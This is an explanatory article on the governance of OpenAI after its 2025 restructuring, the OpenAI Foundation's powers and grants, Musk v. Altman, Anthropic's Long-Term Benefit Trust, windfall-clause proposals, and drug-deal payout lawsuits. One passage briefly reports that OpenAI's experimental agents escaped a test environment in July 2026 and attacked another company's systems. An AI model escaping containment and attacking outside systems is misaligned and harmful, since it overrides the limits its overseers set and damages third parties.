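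Whether this was a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so the table assumes that investors and employees would have reached them once the company had paid out $1 trillion in total. The table leaves out the warrant.

| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
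| $1.32 trillion | $344 billion | $344 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

On these assumptions, the nonprofit is better off with the new stake unless OpenAI pays out more than about $1.3 trillion. Above that, it loses heavily compared with the old profit cap, which OpenAI had adopted for a future in which AGI made the company extremely profitable. The warrant would recover some of the difference, but its size is also undisclosed. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction, so the states may have seen figures that the public has not.

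### What changed in October 2025

Jennings and Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, had leverage because OpenAI wanted to restructure without a legal fight over its charitable assets. Under its December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with no special control over the business, though it could have given money to health care, education and science. After a review that took more than a year in Delaware, neither attorney general objected to a revised plan, but each attached conditions.

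The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that can vote on directors.

On safety and security matters, the directors may now consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they have the usual duty of PBC directors to balance competing interests, which in Delaware include those of people affected by the business. Claims Journal (2026) notes that the board decides how to weigh these interests. Delaware law protects the board's decision as long as the directors are informed and disinterested and at least some sensible people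 would approve it.

Most benefit-sharing falls into this second category. If the PBC's directors considered offering its best model free to clinics in 60 poor countries, at a cost of $500 million a year, they could decide that investors need the money more. The Foundation could replace them, but an attorney general would find it very hard to get a court to order the program.

The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit contains these further commitments, most of which also appear in Delaware's list:

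- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the PBC to reduce risks, and can halt a model's release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the PBC's board, and within a year at least one other Foundation director also had to serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The PBC must give the Foundation the research, technology and staff it reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's view prevails.
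- The PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission.
- The PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

The memorandum does not set an amount of money, list recipients or give a date for delivering benefits. The free services go to the Foundation, not to the public.

### Who can enforce which promise

California's memorandum is the easier of the two agreements to enforce in court. Both sides accept the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The Delaware commitments were conditions of a Statement of No Objection, and Jennings could presumably rely on them in a suit against the Foundation's directors in the state's Court of Chancery.

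| Promise | Main legal source | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation directors must advance the mission | Certificate of incorporation, Delaware charity law | The attorneys general |
| The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors | PBC certificate, state agreements | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety | PBC certificate, state agreements | Shareholders, including the Foundation; the attorneys general, mainly through the Foundation |
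| The safety committee can halt a release | Contract between the Foundation and the PBC, state agreements | The Foundation; the attorneys general |
| Annual public report | State agreements | The attorneys general |
| PBC directors balance profit and mission in other decisions | Delaware PBC law | Shareholders with a large enough holding |

The public has the least protection in the last row. Delaware lets shareholders sue over the balance only if together they hold at least 2 percent of the company. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a 2 percent stake was worth $10 billion. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million will be enough. Far more people could then bring a claim, though most of them would have bought their shares to make money.

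Delaware's statute requires PBCs only to give shareholders a statement every two years, although Claims Journal describes an annual report to shareholders and the public as a standard duty of PBCs. OpenAI's annual public report is therefore a gain from the negotiations.

The California memorandum has some weaknesses. The parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so a court enforcing a promise about the PBC's conduct might have to order the Foundation to use its control over the company. Many of the control provisions last only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board can give up those shares. The Foundation must notify Bonta's office 21 days before it consents to a change of control or to a reduction in the shares' rights, and it must pay for any experts the office needs. But the office cannot veto either step, so it would have three weeks to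 prepare a case and persuade a judge to intervene.

Bonta's agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information. If OpenAI turns out to have hidden something material, he could argue that he is no longer bound.

### Preserved or weakened?

The argument that the mission survived relies mostly on comparing the outcome with the December 2024 plan. The California Attorney General said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". Not For Private Gain, which had fought the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal. It particularly valued the safety committee's approval rights and the rule that the mission alone governs safety decisions. The Foundation also has money now, and the attorneys general can check specific promises instead of a broad duty.

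The nonprofit has much less power than it had before October 2025, though. It used to control the business at management level, and the mission came before profit in every decision. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded AGI from Microsoft's license to its technology. Both AGI arrangements have ended. Previously, the nonprofit might have decided that humanity was better off if OpenAI did not sell AGI at all. It could now try to prevent such sales only by raising a safety objection or replacing the PBC's directors.

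Shareholders also gained the power to remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If votes follow the 2025 shareholdings and the Foundation votes against, about 90 percent of the remaining shares would have to support the removal. That would be difficult to achieve, and the Foundation would choose the replacement. But removal would become easier as new share issues diluted the Foundation's stake, which may influence directors who want to keep their seats.

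The Foundation still appoints OpenAI's whole board, so Fortune overstates the change when it treats the 74 percent of equity held by others as control that the Foundation gave up. Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years and finally removed every reference to safety. That is a worrying sign of how the company sees itself, but it did not change the legal purpose, because California's memorandum ties the mission to the certificate of incorporation.

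The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI is in a similar position. OpenAI must keep publishing it, and an attorney in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise would need to be in the PBC's certificate to legally bind the company, and it isn't.

On balance, the restructuring protected the nonprofit's right to object to dangerous products much better than it protected the public's claim to the gains. Whether even the right to object works depends on who sits on the boards.

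### The first year

The best evidence so far that OpenAI's safety committee has an effect comes from its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit by OpenAI's cofounder Elon Musk, that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and that its requests for more data had held up other releases. He reported no pushback from the company. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

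In July 2026 OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems, a serious test of the Foundation's oversight. Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs, and found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization, even though the nonprofit's main remaining power is to stop unsafe releases.

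Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the PBC's board as well, so the same people are supposed to negotiate for both sides when the two bodies disagree. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former trustee of Anthropic's trust, to the Foundation's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year, this met the deadline for a second director who serves only on that board, with about six weeks to spare.

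Some directors have other interests too. The review describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, its president, Greg Brockman, and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. OpenAI signed it about two months after the California memorandum. The memorandum lets the PBC's board decide which directors are independent, and these shareholdings make the board's judgment harder to rely on, even though they don't prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI.

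By September, the PBC had not published its first annual report on the mission, which was due around the end of October. The report matters because so much else is hidden. Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments and reached these verdicts:

| Verdict in September 2026 | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partly compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
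| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The last row covers three commitments, of which one was uncertain and two were not yet due. The coalition opposed the restructuring and has no obvious reason to be generous, but it had to presume compliance in eight cases because the relevant contracts, meetings and training records are private. The attorneys general can request information that the public can't see, and senior PBC staff must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter.

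The Foundation has become the largest American charity by estimated assets. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to its tax filing, as reported by the New York Times and excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, but that sum can't fairly be compared with $167 billion, because the Foundation started the year with about $14 million and received its new stake only in late October.

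The 2026 figures are a better guide. The Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The approvals equal about 0.6 percent of its assets at the end of 2025. If the Foundation were classified as a private foundation, which it is not, it would generally have to distribute about 5 percent a year, or more than $8 billion. It has also announced a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience with no deadline, which would take 25 years to meet at $1 billion a year.

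The OpenAI Foundation has decent reasons to start slowly, since it had almost no grantmaking staff before March 2026 and its wealth consists of shares in a company that is not yet listed. Still, the $1 billion is a gift, and the directors chose its size, timing and recipients. The Foundation lists life sciences and AI resilience among its priorities, and a health ministry that would prefer cash has no claim to any.

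OpenAI was reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares to pay for grants, but it would also bring in many new investors with no attachment to the mission. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

### California goes to court

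Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC on November 16, 2026, over the July attack and OpenAI's safety practices. The consumer protection and nuisance claims do not directly test the charitable duty. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation.

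Even 10,000 violations would cost each defendant only $25 million, so the orders and the profits matter more than the penalties. A fine on the Foundation would also take money meant for the charity's beneficiaries, who are the same public Bonta would be protecting as consumers. This is one reason to prefer orders that change how the company operates.

In the complaint, the California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that every major AI lab faced the same challenge. No court has ruled on the dispute. If the allegation is true, a year of promised meetings did not give the state the information it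 needed, and outside beneficiaries would have even less chance of getting it.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's charitable promise without an attorney general. He had helped found OpenAI, donated about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, arguing that Altman and Brockman had used charitable donations to build a business for private profit. By then he owned a competing AI company, xAI.

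Musk first had to show that he had standing to sue. California's 2023 ruling on directors protects the standing of those who are on the board when they sue, and Musk had left the board six years earlier. He instead based his standing on his donations, claiming that they had created a trust because he gave them for a specific charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let him take that claim to trial, even though some of the money had reached OpenAI through intermediaries. Bonta's office had declined to join the case in 2025 because it did not see how the suit served the public interest.

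By the time of the trial in spring 2026, Musk's main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, plus a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. He wanted up to $134 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring reversed.

On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had filed his claims against OpenAI after the legal deadline, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed them. The deadline for the charitable trust claim was three years, so events before August 2021 were critical. OpenAI had announced its capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Musk had known about the company's direction for years. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

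Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on the central question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. But the decision showed how hard it is to time a suit against an organization that changes gradually. In 2019 a donor might reasonably have waited to see whether the profit cap worked. By the time OpenAI abandoned the cap, the original claim was too old. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring many charitable trust claims, so public enforcement is less vulnerable to this problem if the attorney general is willing to sue.

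### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a Delaware PBC and was never a charity, so no attorney general has the role in its affairs that Jennings and Bonta have in OpenAI's. Its founders created a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, to choose some of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which should make them harder for investors to influence than directors who depend on shareholders' votes.

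The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. That number was to grow in stages to a majority of the board, depending on time and on how much money the company had raised. The trust's appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The directors it elects must still balance profit and mission, like any other PBC directors. They can vote against the trustees' wishes, and the trustees' main recourse is to replace them.

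When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power over the board. Anthropic called this power a failsafe for an untested design, which is a fair reason to include it, since self-selecting trustees might perform badly and nobody else could remove them. But it also makes the trust least secure when nearly all the investors want the same thing, such as a profitable product that the trustees oppose.

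| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity | Purpose trust, with a goal instead of named beneficiaries |
| Power over the board | Appoints all PBC directors | Elects a majority of directors |
| Claim on profits | About 26 percent of equity in October 2025, plus a warrant | None comparable |
| Change against its will | Shareholders can remove some directors | A shareholder supermajority can alter the trust |
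| Public enforcer | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None with a comparable role |

The trust's terms allow Anthropic, and groups of shareholders that have held enough of its stock for long enough, to enforce them in court. Members of the public cannot enforce the terms, and they have no claim against the trustees or the company for ignoring the long-term benefit of humanity. The most likely claimants are investors, whose interests the trust exists to keep in check.

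If share ownership widened, thousands of small shareholders would find it harder to assemble the supermajority needed to weaken the trust, unless a few large funds held most of the votes. They would also find it harder to form a group large enough to sue if the trustees neglected their duties. The trust could therefore become more durable but less accountable. Even at its strongest, it only decides who runs Anthropic and has no pool of profits to distribute.

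## Contracts to give away very large AI profits

Under a windfall clause, an AI company would promise by contract, years in advance, to give away part of its profits if they ever became very large compared with the world economy. The contract would fix the amount, whereas the OpenAI Foundation decides for itself how much to give away and Anthropic's trust has no profits to share. According to the EA Forum's *windfall clause* page, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops it in detail.

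### The formula

The formula works like income tax brackets, except that the thresholds are percentages of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration. The dollar figures assume world output of $120 trillion, roughly the current level.

| Annual profit before tax, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of this part given away |
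|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing. A company with a profit of $5 trillion would owe:

1. nothing on the first $120 billion
2. 1 percent of the next $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion
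3. 20 percent of the remaining $3.8 trillion, or $760 billion

The company would owe a total of $770.8 billion, about 15 percent of its profit. It would owe less on the same profit if world output were higher. O'Keefe and colleagues calculated that it would owe $488 billion in 2060, when they expected world output to be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars.

In 2020, Saudi Aramco was the only company above the first threshold. A few technology companies have since reached it. Alphabet earned about $120 billion before tax in 2024, when world output was about $111 trillion, so it would have owed 1 percent of the $9 billion above the threshold, or $90 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have lost money for most of their history and would have owed nothing.

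The high rates start far above this. A company ten times as profitable as Alphabet was in 2024 would still give away less than 1 percent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues intended this, because they were writing for an unlikely future in which one company earns more than most countries. But it means AI could make its owners extremely rich while the clause raised little.

### Why sign early

A promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars is cheap while the profits are unlikely and far off. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year, forever, from 2060. They take 10 percent off the value of a payment for each year of waiting, which makes the promise worth $649 million, about 60 percent more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The usual method of discounting at 10 percent, which divides by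 1.1 for each year, gives $1.08 billion, which a large company could still afford.

The promise costs much more if the profits are expected sooner. If the company had a 10 percent chance of owing the same amount starting ten years after signing, the promise would cost it about $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore call their project time-sensitive. They accept that signing is, if anything, evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon.

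The company would get the benefits of signing right away. It might find it easier to recruit researchers who care about the public good, and governments might be slower to tax or seize its assets. These benefits are plausible but hard to measure, and a company could get some of them from a vaguer promise that costs nothing.

The 1 percent bracket also has a practical purpose. A company that has made small payments for several years will find it harder to argue that it never meant the contract to be binding, and the fund receiving the money will have some practice spending it.

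### Would corporate law allow it?

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors can donate company money if they believe the gift is good for the company. Courts rarely question that belief, but they require gifts to be reasonable. They have used the limit on federal tax deductions for corporate giving, which is 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. The $770.8 billion payment would be well above that.

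O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought in more than $5.3 billion, although investors had valued the whole company at about $100 million earlier that year. The options looked reasonable when Facebook granted them, and their later value did not make them improper.

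The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because stock options give an executive a reason to stay and work hard, while a windfall clause mostly earns goodwill. Directors would need some evidence that the goodwill was worth the cost. The argument is also strongest for the companies least likely to have to pay, since directors could defend a promise with an expected cost of $1 billion much more easily than one that costs $207 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic could defend such a promise more easily than Alphabet because they are public benefit corporations.

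A shareholder who objected would probably have to sue soon after the signing. Delaware courts usually apply a three-year limit to claims that directors breached their duties. In a case about a ten-year shipping contract, the court held that payments under the contract were not new wrongs that restarted the time limit. If courts treated a windfall clause the same way, shareholders could not wait until the first enormous payment came due to challenge the decision to sign.

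The clause must also be a valid contract. American courts often won't enforce a promise to make a gift unless the recipient gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. The fund could provide this by promising to set up programs and publicize the company's donations. Without such an exchange, a court might still enforce the promise if the fund had relied on it. Under an influential summary of American contract law, charitable pledges are binding even without proof of reliance, but California and New York require actual reliance. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, writing a real exchange into the contract would be safer.

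### Who could sue, and who could cancel

The fund would be a party to the contract and could sue if the company did not pay. Members of the public generally could not sue the company unless the contract named them as third-party beneficiaries. One version in the 2020 report, the Windfall Trust, would make everyone alive an equal beneficiary, so the $770.8 billion would come to about $94 each. Beneficiaries could take the trustees to court for mismanaging the money, but collecting it from the company would normally be the trustees' job.

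O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving an outside party a contractual right to monitor the fund and sue its managers. The fund would then depend less on a state attorney general, who has many other charities to supervise.

A later board of directors could not cancel or change the contract without the other party's consent. By contrast, it could repeal an earlier board's policy on its own, and with enough shareholder votes it could usually amend the company's certificate of incorporation. How well the contract holds therefore depends on how independent the other party is from the company. The nonprofit that gave up OpenAI's profit caps in 2025 also controlled the business that benefited from the change. A windfall fund whose directors worked for the company could agree to a similar deal.

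Even an independent fund might struggle against a company that earned several percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the company pay the fund's legal fees and share with the fund any AI system that would give the company an advantage in court. They concede that these measures might not be enough if the company used its wealth to influence judges or lawmakers.

### A model of the race

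A company that fears losing a race to build advanced AI may cut back on safety work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses game theory to study whether the clause would reduce the pressure to do so. It extends an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each company has a level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do. More safety work slows the company down but, if it wins, lowers the chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

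A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why the clause could help. Two companies know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. If a company wins safely, the win is worth 1 to that company and 0.2 to its rival. Each company chooses a safety level, which is its probability of avoiding a disaster if it wins. A company that chooses 0.6 therefore has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins.

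The trailing company can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least 0.2 below the leader's. The leader can be careful up to the point where overtaking becomes worthwhile for its rival:

safety = lead × value of winning ÷ (value of winning − value of losing)

Without a clause, safety is 0.2 × 1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. If the winner gives away 0.2 and the loser values the donation as much as its own money, winning is worth 0.8 and losing is worth 0.4, so safety rises to 0.4. If the loser places no value on the donation, safety rises only to about 0.27. The clause therefore raises safety much more when the companies care about the causes it funds.

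In the fuller model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova and colleagues found that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They also compared an early clause, which companies sign before they know each other's capabilities, with a late one. When everyone's capabilities are public, companies often have a wider range of late clauses worth joining than early ones. Companies that signed early would therefore rarely want to withdraw after learning how strong their competitors were.

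The model's result on withdrawal is encouraging about whether a company would keep its promise after learning that it is in second place. It doesn't cover a company that has already won and owes $770.8 billion, which would have different reasons to break its promise. Whether that company paid would depend on the contract and the courts.

### Who would control the donations

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, Larks (2023) argues that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers. Ordinary profits belong to shareholders, including pension funds, while a chief executive might have great influence over where donations go.

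Suppose a chief executive owns 10 percent of the company that earns $5 trillion. Without the clause, the executive's share is $500 billion. With the clause, the company keeps $4.23 trillion, and the executive's share is $423 billion. But an executive who also chooses who receives the other $770.8 billion controls nearly $1.2 trillion. The clause then makes winning the race more attractive to the executive, even though it makes winning less profitable for the other shareholders.

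One reply to Larks's objection is that the executive would not choose the recipients, because all the arrangements sketched in the 2020 report send the money to a separate fund or trust. This is a good answer if the fund or trust really is separate from the company, but the report also suggests giving companies some influence over spending to encourage them to sign. The objection is a strong reason to leave that concession out.

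Another reply is to let shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. That would take the extra power away from the executive, but it would also make the clause much weaker, because shareholders who already give to charity could count those gifts toward their share and give no more than before.

### Pledges by founders and employees

No AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause, although OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report. OpenAI's abandoned profit cap is the nearest equivalent. An older, smaller example is Google, which said before its 2004 stock market listing that it planned to contribute about 1 percent of its equity and profits to charitable work in some form. Google acted on this the following year, but it had only stated an intention.

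Individuals have gone further. OpenAI's Sam Altman has signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away more than half their wealth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. The Giving Pledge is not legally binding, but the Founders Pledge, which technology entrepreneurs can join, binds its members to give a chosen percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares.

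These pledges can produce money much sooner than a windfall clause. A founder who owns 2 percent of a company worth $1 trillion and gives away 80 percent of the stake donates $16 billion, even if the company has never made a profit. But the donor usually picks the causes and the timing, and the pledge doesn't cover the other 98 percent of the company. If a founder pledged to fund medical research in California, for example, a country that expected a share of the gains from AI would have no claim to the money.

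### Ways to shrink the profit

A company that owes a share of its profits has an incentive to report less profit. Suppose it has $3 trillion in revenue and $1 trillion in costs, and owes $170.8 billion on the $2 trillion profit. If it spends another $800 billion on research and counts all of it as a cost that year, its profit falls to $1.2 trillion and its payment falls to $10.8 billion.

The clause makes every extra dollar of research cost the shareholders 80 cents, so the company has a reason to spend more on research than it otherwise would, although spending $800 billion only to save $160 billion would be foolish. The extra spending becomes more profitable if the money goes to a supplier that the same shareholders own.

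Splitting the company would save even more. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe $250.8 billion, while two companies with $1.2 trillion each would owe $21.6 billion in total. An antitrust breakup could have this effect even if the company acted in good faith.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer several of the simpler tricks for avoiding payment. The contract could count the profits of the parent company and all its subsidiaries together, so moving income between them would not change the total. Paying the profits out as dividends would not work either, because a company must account for its debts before it can pay dividends. But companies with the same owners and no common parent would need a separate rule.

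Their answer on asset sales is less convincing. They argue that selling AI technology to a company outside the clause would be pointless because the sale price would count as profit. That holds if the technology is already producing a windfall, but it might instead have a 20 percent chance of earning $5 trillion in one year and otherwise earn nothing. A buyer outside the clause might then pay up to $1 trillion for it. The seller would owe $8.8 billion on that price, compared with an expected payment of about $154 billion if it kept the technology. To prevent this, the contract would have to bind the buyer, as the Plant Treaty's standard contract does when a company transfers a patent.

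### Revenue, shares and warrants

Profit is not the only possible base for payment:

| Base | How the company could reduce the payment | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Add costs, split up, or move income elsewhere | Recipients may get nothing during years of heavy investment |
| Revenue | Move sales to a company outside the contract | The company owes money even when it makes a loss |
| Shares | Issue new shares to others, or pay no dividends | Existing owners give something up immediately |
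| Warrants | Issue new shares, or wait for the warrants to expire | They are worth nothing below a set share price |

Revenue is the easiest measure to check. In the example above, a 1 percent share of revenue would be $30 billion both before and after the extra research spending. The South African rooibos levy, which is based on a purchase price, has a similar strength. But the company would still owe $30 billion if its costs rose to $3.1 trillion and it lost money, so a revenue share needs either a low rate or a high threshold.

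Recipients who hold shares don't need to argue about accounting every year. If the company grows, their stake grows in value, as the OpenAI Foundation's has. They also get a shareholder's legal rights. The main danger is dilution. If a fund holds 5 percent of the shares and the company doubles the number of shares by selling new ones to investors, the fund is left with 2.5 percent of a company that has more cash.

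O'Keefe and colleagues favor shares for a different reason. They worry that investors might avoid a company that had promised away its future profits, so they suggest giving the fund stock and letting the company sell new shares with a stronger claim to the windfall. This would reassure new investors at the fund's expense. Unless the contract limited these senior shares, the company could issue so many that little was left for anyone else.

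A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion and gives the fund a warrant to buy 5 percent of its shares at a price that values the company at $5 trillion. If the company reaches $15 trillion, the warrant is worth about $500 billion, ignoring dilution. If it reaches only $4 trillion, the warrant is worth nothing. Such a warrant does roughly what a windfall clause aims to do, and companies should find it easier to accept than giving away shares today. But it must expire late and include protection against dilution.

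The 2020 report also considers basing payments on the company's total stock market value, which managers could not hold down for long without angering shareholders. Under this arrangement, the company might owe money in a year without profits, though it could pay in shares.

### Sanofi and the Genzyme shareholders

Drug companies already make large payments that depend on uncertain future success, and former shareholders of acquired companies have sued two of them. When one company buys another, they may disagree about how much an unfinished drug is worth. The buyer can resolve this with contingent value rights (CVRs), which pay the former shareholders extra if the drug reaches agreed milestones. As with a windfall clause, the buyer signs while the payment is uncertain and then controls much of what determines whether it has to pay.

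The French company Sanofi bought Genzyme for $20.1 billion in 2011. For each share, Genzyme's owners got $74 and a contingent value right (CVR) linked to Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug. Each CVR would pay another $1 if American regulators approved the drug by a certain date, and more if it met sales targets that began at $400 million a year. Regulators rejected the drug at first, then approved it in 2014, months after the deadline. Sales then missed the first target.

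The trustee for the CVR holders sued in 2015, accusing Sanofi of submitting a poor application and failing to promote the drug. Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi pays $315M to settle claims it delayed Lemtrada* reports the more specific allegation that Sanofi had counted the milestone payments as a cost when judging whether the drug was worth pursuing. A windfall clause could distort decisions in the same way, since managers would include the donation when forecasting a product's earnings.

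The holders claimed they were due between $708 million and $3.8 billion, according to BioPharma Dive. They settled for $315 million in October 2019, and Sanofi admitted no wrongdoing. Sanofi (2019) gave the trustee's estimate that about $107 million would go to lawyers, the trustee and the investors who had paid for the lawsuit. The remaining roughly $208 million would be divided among all the holders, including those investors, at about $0.88 per CVR. That $208 million was 29 percent of the lowest amount the holders had claimed, and it came more than five years after the missed approval date.

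The suit was possible because some holders had enough at stake to finance it in return for a share of the proceeds. A fund for health ministries in poor countries might not find such backers. A windfall clause could therefore require the company to deposit money for legal costs when it signs.

### Bristol Myers and the 36 days

Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019 for $80.3 billion. For each Celgene share, it paid $50, one of its own shares and a contingent value right (CVR). The CVR would pay $9 if American regulators approved three Celgene drugs, each by its own deadline, and nothing if any approval was late.

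The first and third drugs met their deadlines. The second, a cancer treatment called Breyanzi, needed approval by December 31, 2020, but did not get it until February 5, 2021. That 36-day delay canceled a payment of more than $6 billion. The trustee, UMB Bank, sued in June 2021, claiming that Bristol Myers had not made the "diligent efforts" the contract required.

Even an honest company would be under pressure when that much money depends on one date. If the contract had reduced the payment by 1 percent for each day of delay, the holders would still have received 64 percent, and Bristol Myers would have gained much less from being late. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid an all-or-nothing threshold by making the amount owed rise smoothly with profit.

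Most of the litigation so far has been about whether UMB was entitled to sue. Shortly before the deadline, one of the largest CVR investors organized a campaign to replace the original trustee, Equiniti, because of its ties to Bristol Myers. Investors with more than half of the CVRs signed. But the contract gave the vote to registered holders, and nearly all the CVRs were registered to a securities depository's nominee. The investors should have told the nominee to vote on their behalf.

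Bristol Myers had asked questions about the vote at the time, accepted the result and announced the new trustee. It raised the mistake more than two years into the lawsuit. In September 2024 Judge Jesse Furman dismissed the case, then worth $6.4 billion, because of what he called an "inexplicable failure", Claims Journal reported. UMB sued again that November, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Faces Renewed, $6.7B Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024).

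The Second Circuit appeals court revived the first suit on August 13, 2026. *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026) held that the alleged injury was to the trust and its beneficiaries, so a flaw in the trustee's appointment did not take away the court's power to hear the case. Bristol Myers could no longer object to the appointment, having accepted it with full knowledge of the facts.

The second suit has also survived in part. Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit* (2025) reports that Furman allowed a claim that Bristol Myers acted in bad faith by removing the CVRs from the stock exchange. The notices on UMB Bank's *Holders of Contingent Value Rights* page include no trial or settlement. More than five years after the missed deadline, no court has decided whether the company made diligent efforts.

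In May 2026 Furman ruled that a former Celgene shareholder, Travis Rhodes, had no right to enforce the contract himself in the trustee's place, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bristol-Myers Shuts Down Lawsuit Over Celgene Investor Rights* (2026). A single trustee protects a company from thousands of overlapping claims, but a mistake in appointing that trustee can delay everyone's claim for years. A windfall clause could reduce that risk by naming a second organization that may sue if the fund cannot or will not.

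## Taxes, public shareholdings and treaties for sharing AI gains

A windfall clause binds only a company that signs it, but a government can tax every AI company operating in its territory, inspect their accounts and seize assets if they refuse to pay. A compulsory tax would also address the complaint about the Cali Fund that a contributor's competitors could pay nothing. But a government can later change its mind about what to do with the money, and it has much less power over companies abroad.

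### Proposals from companies and politicians

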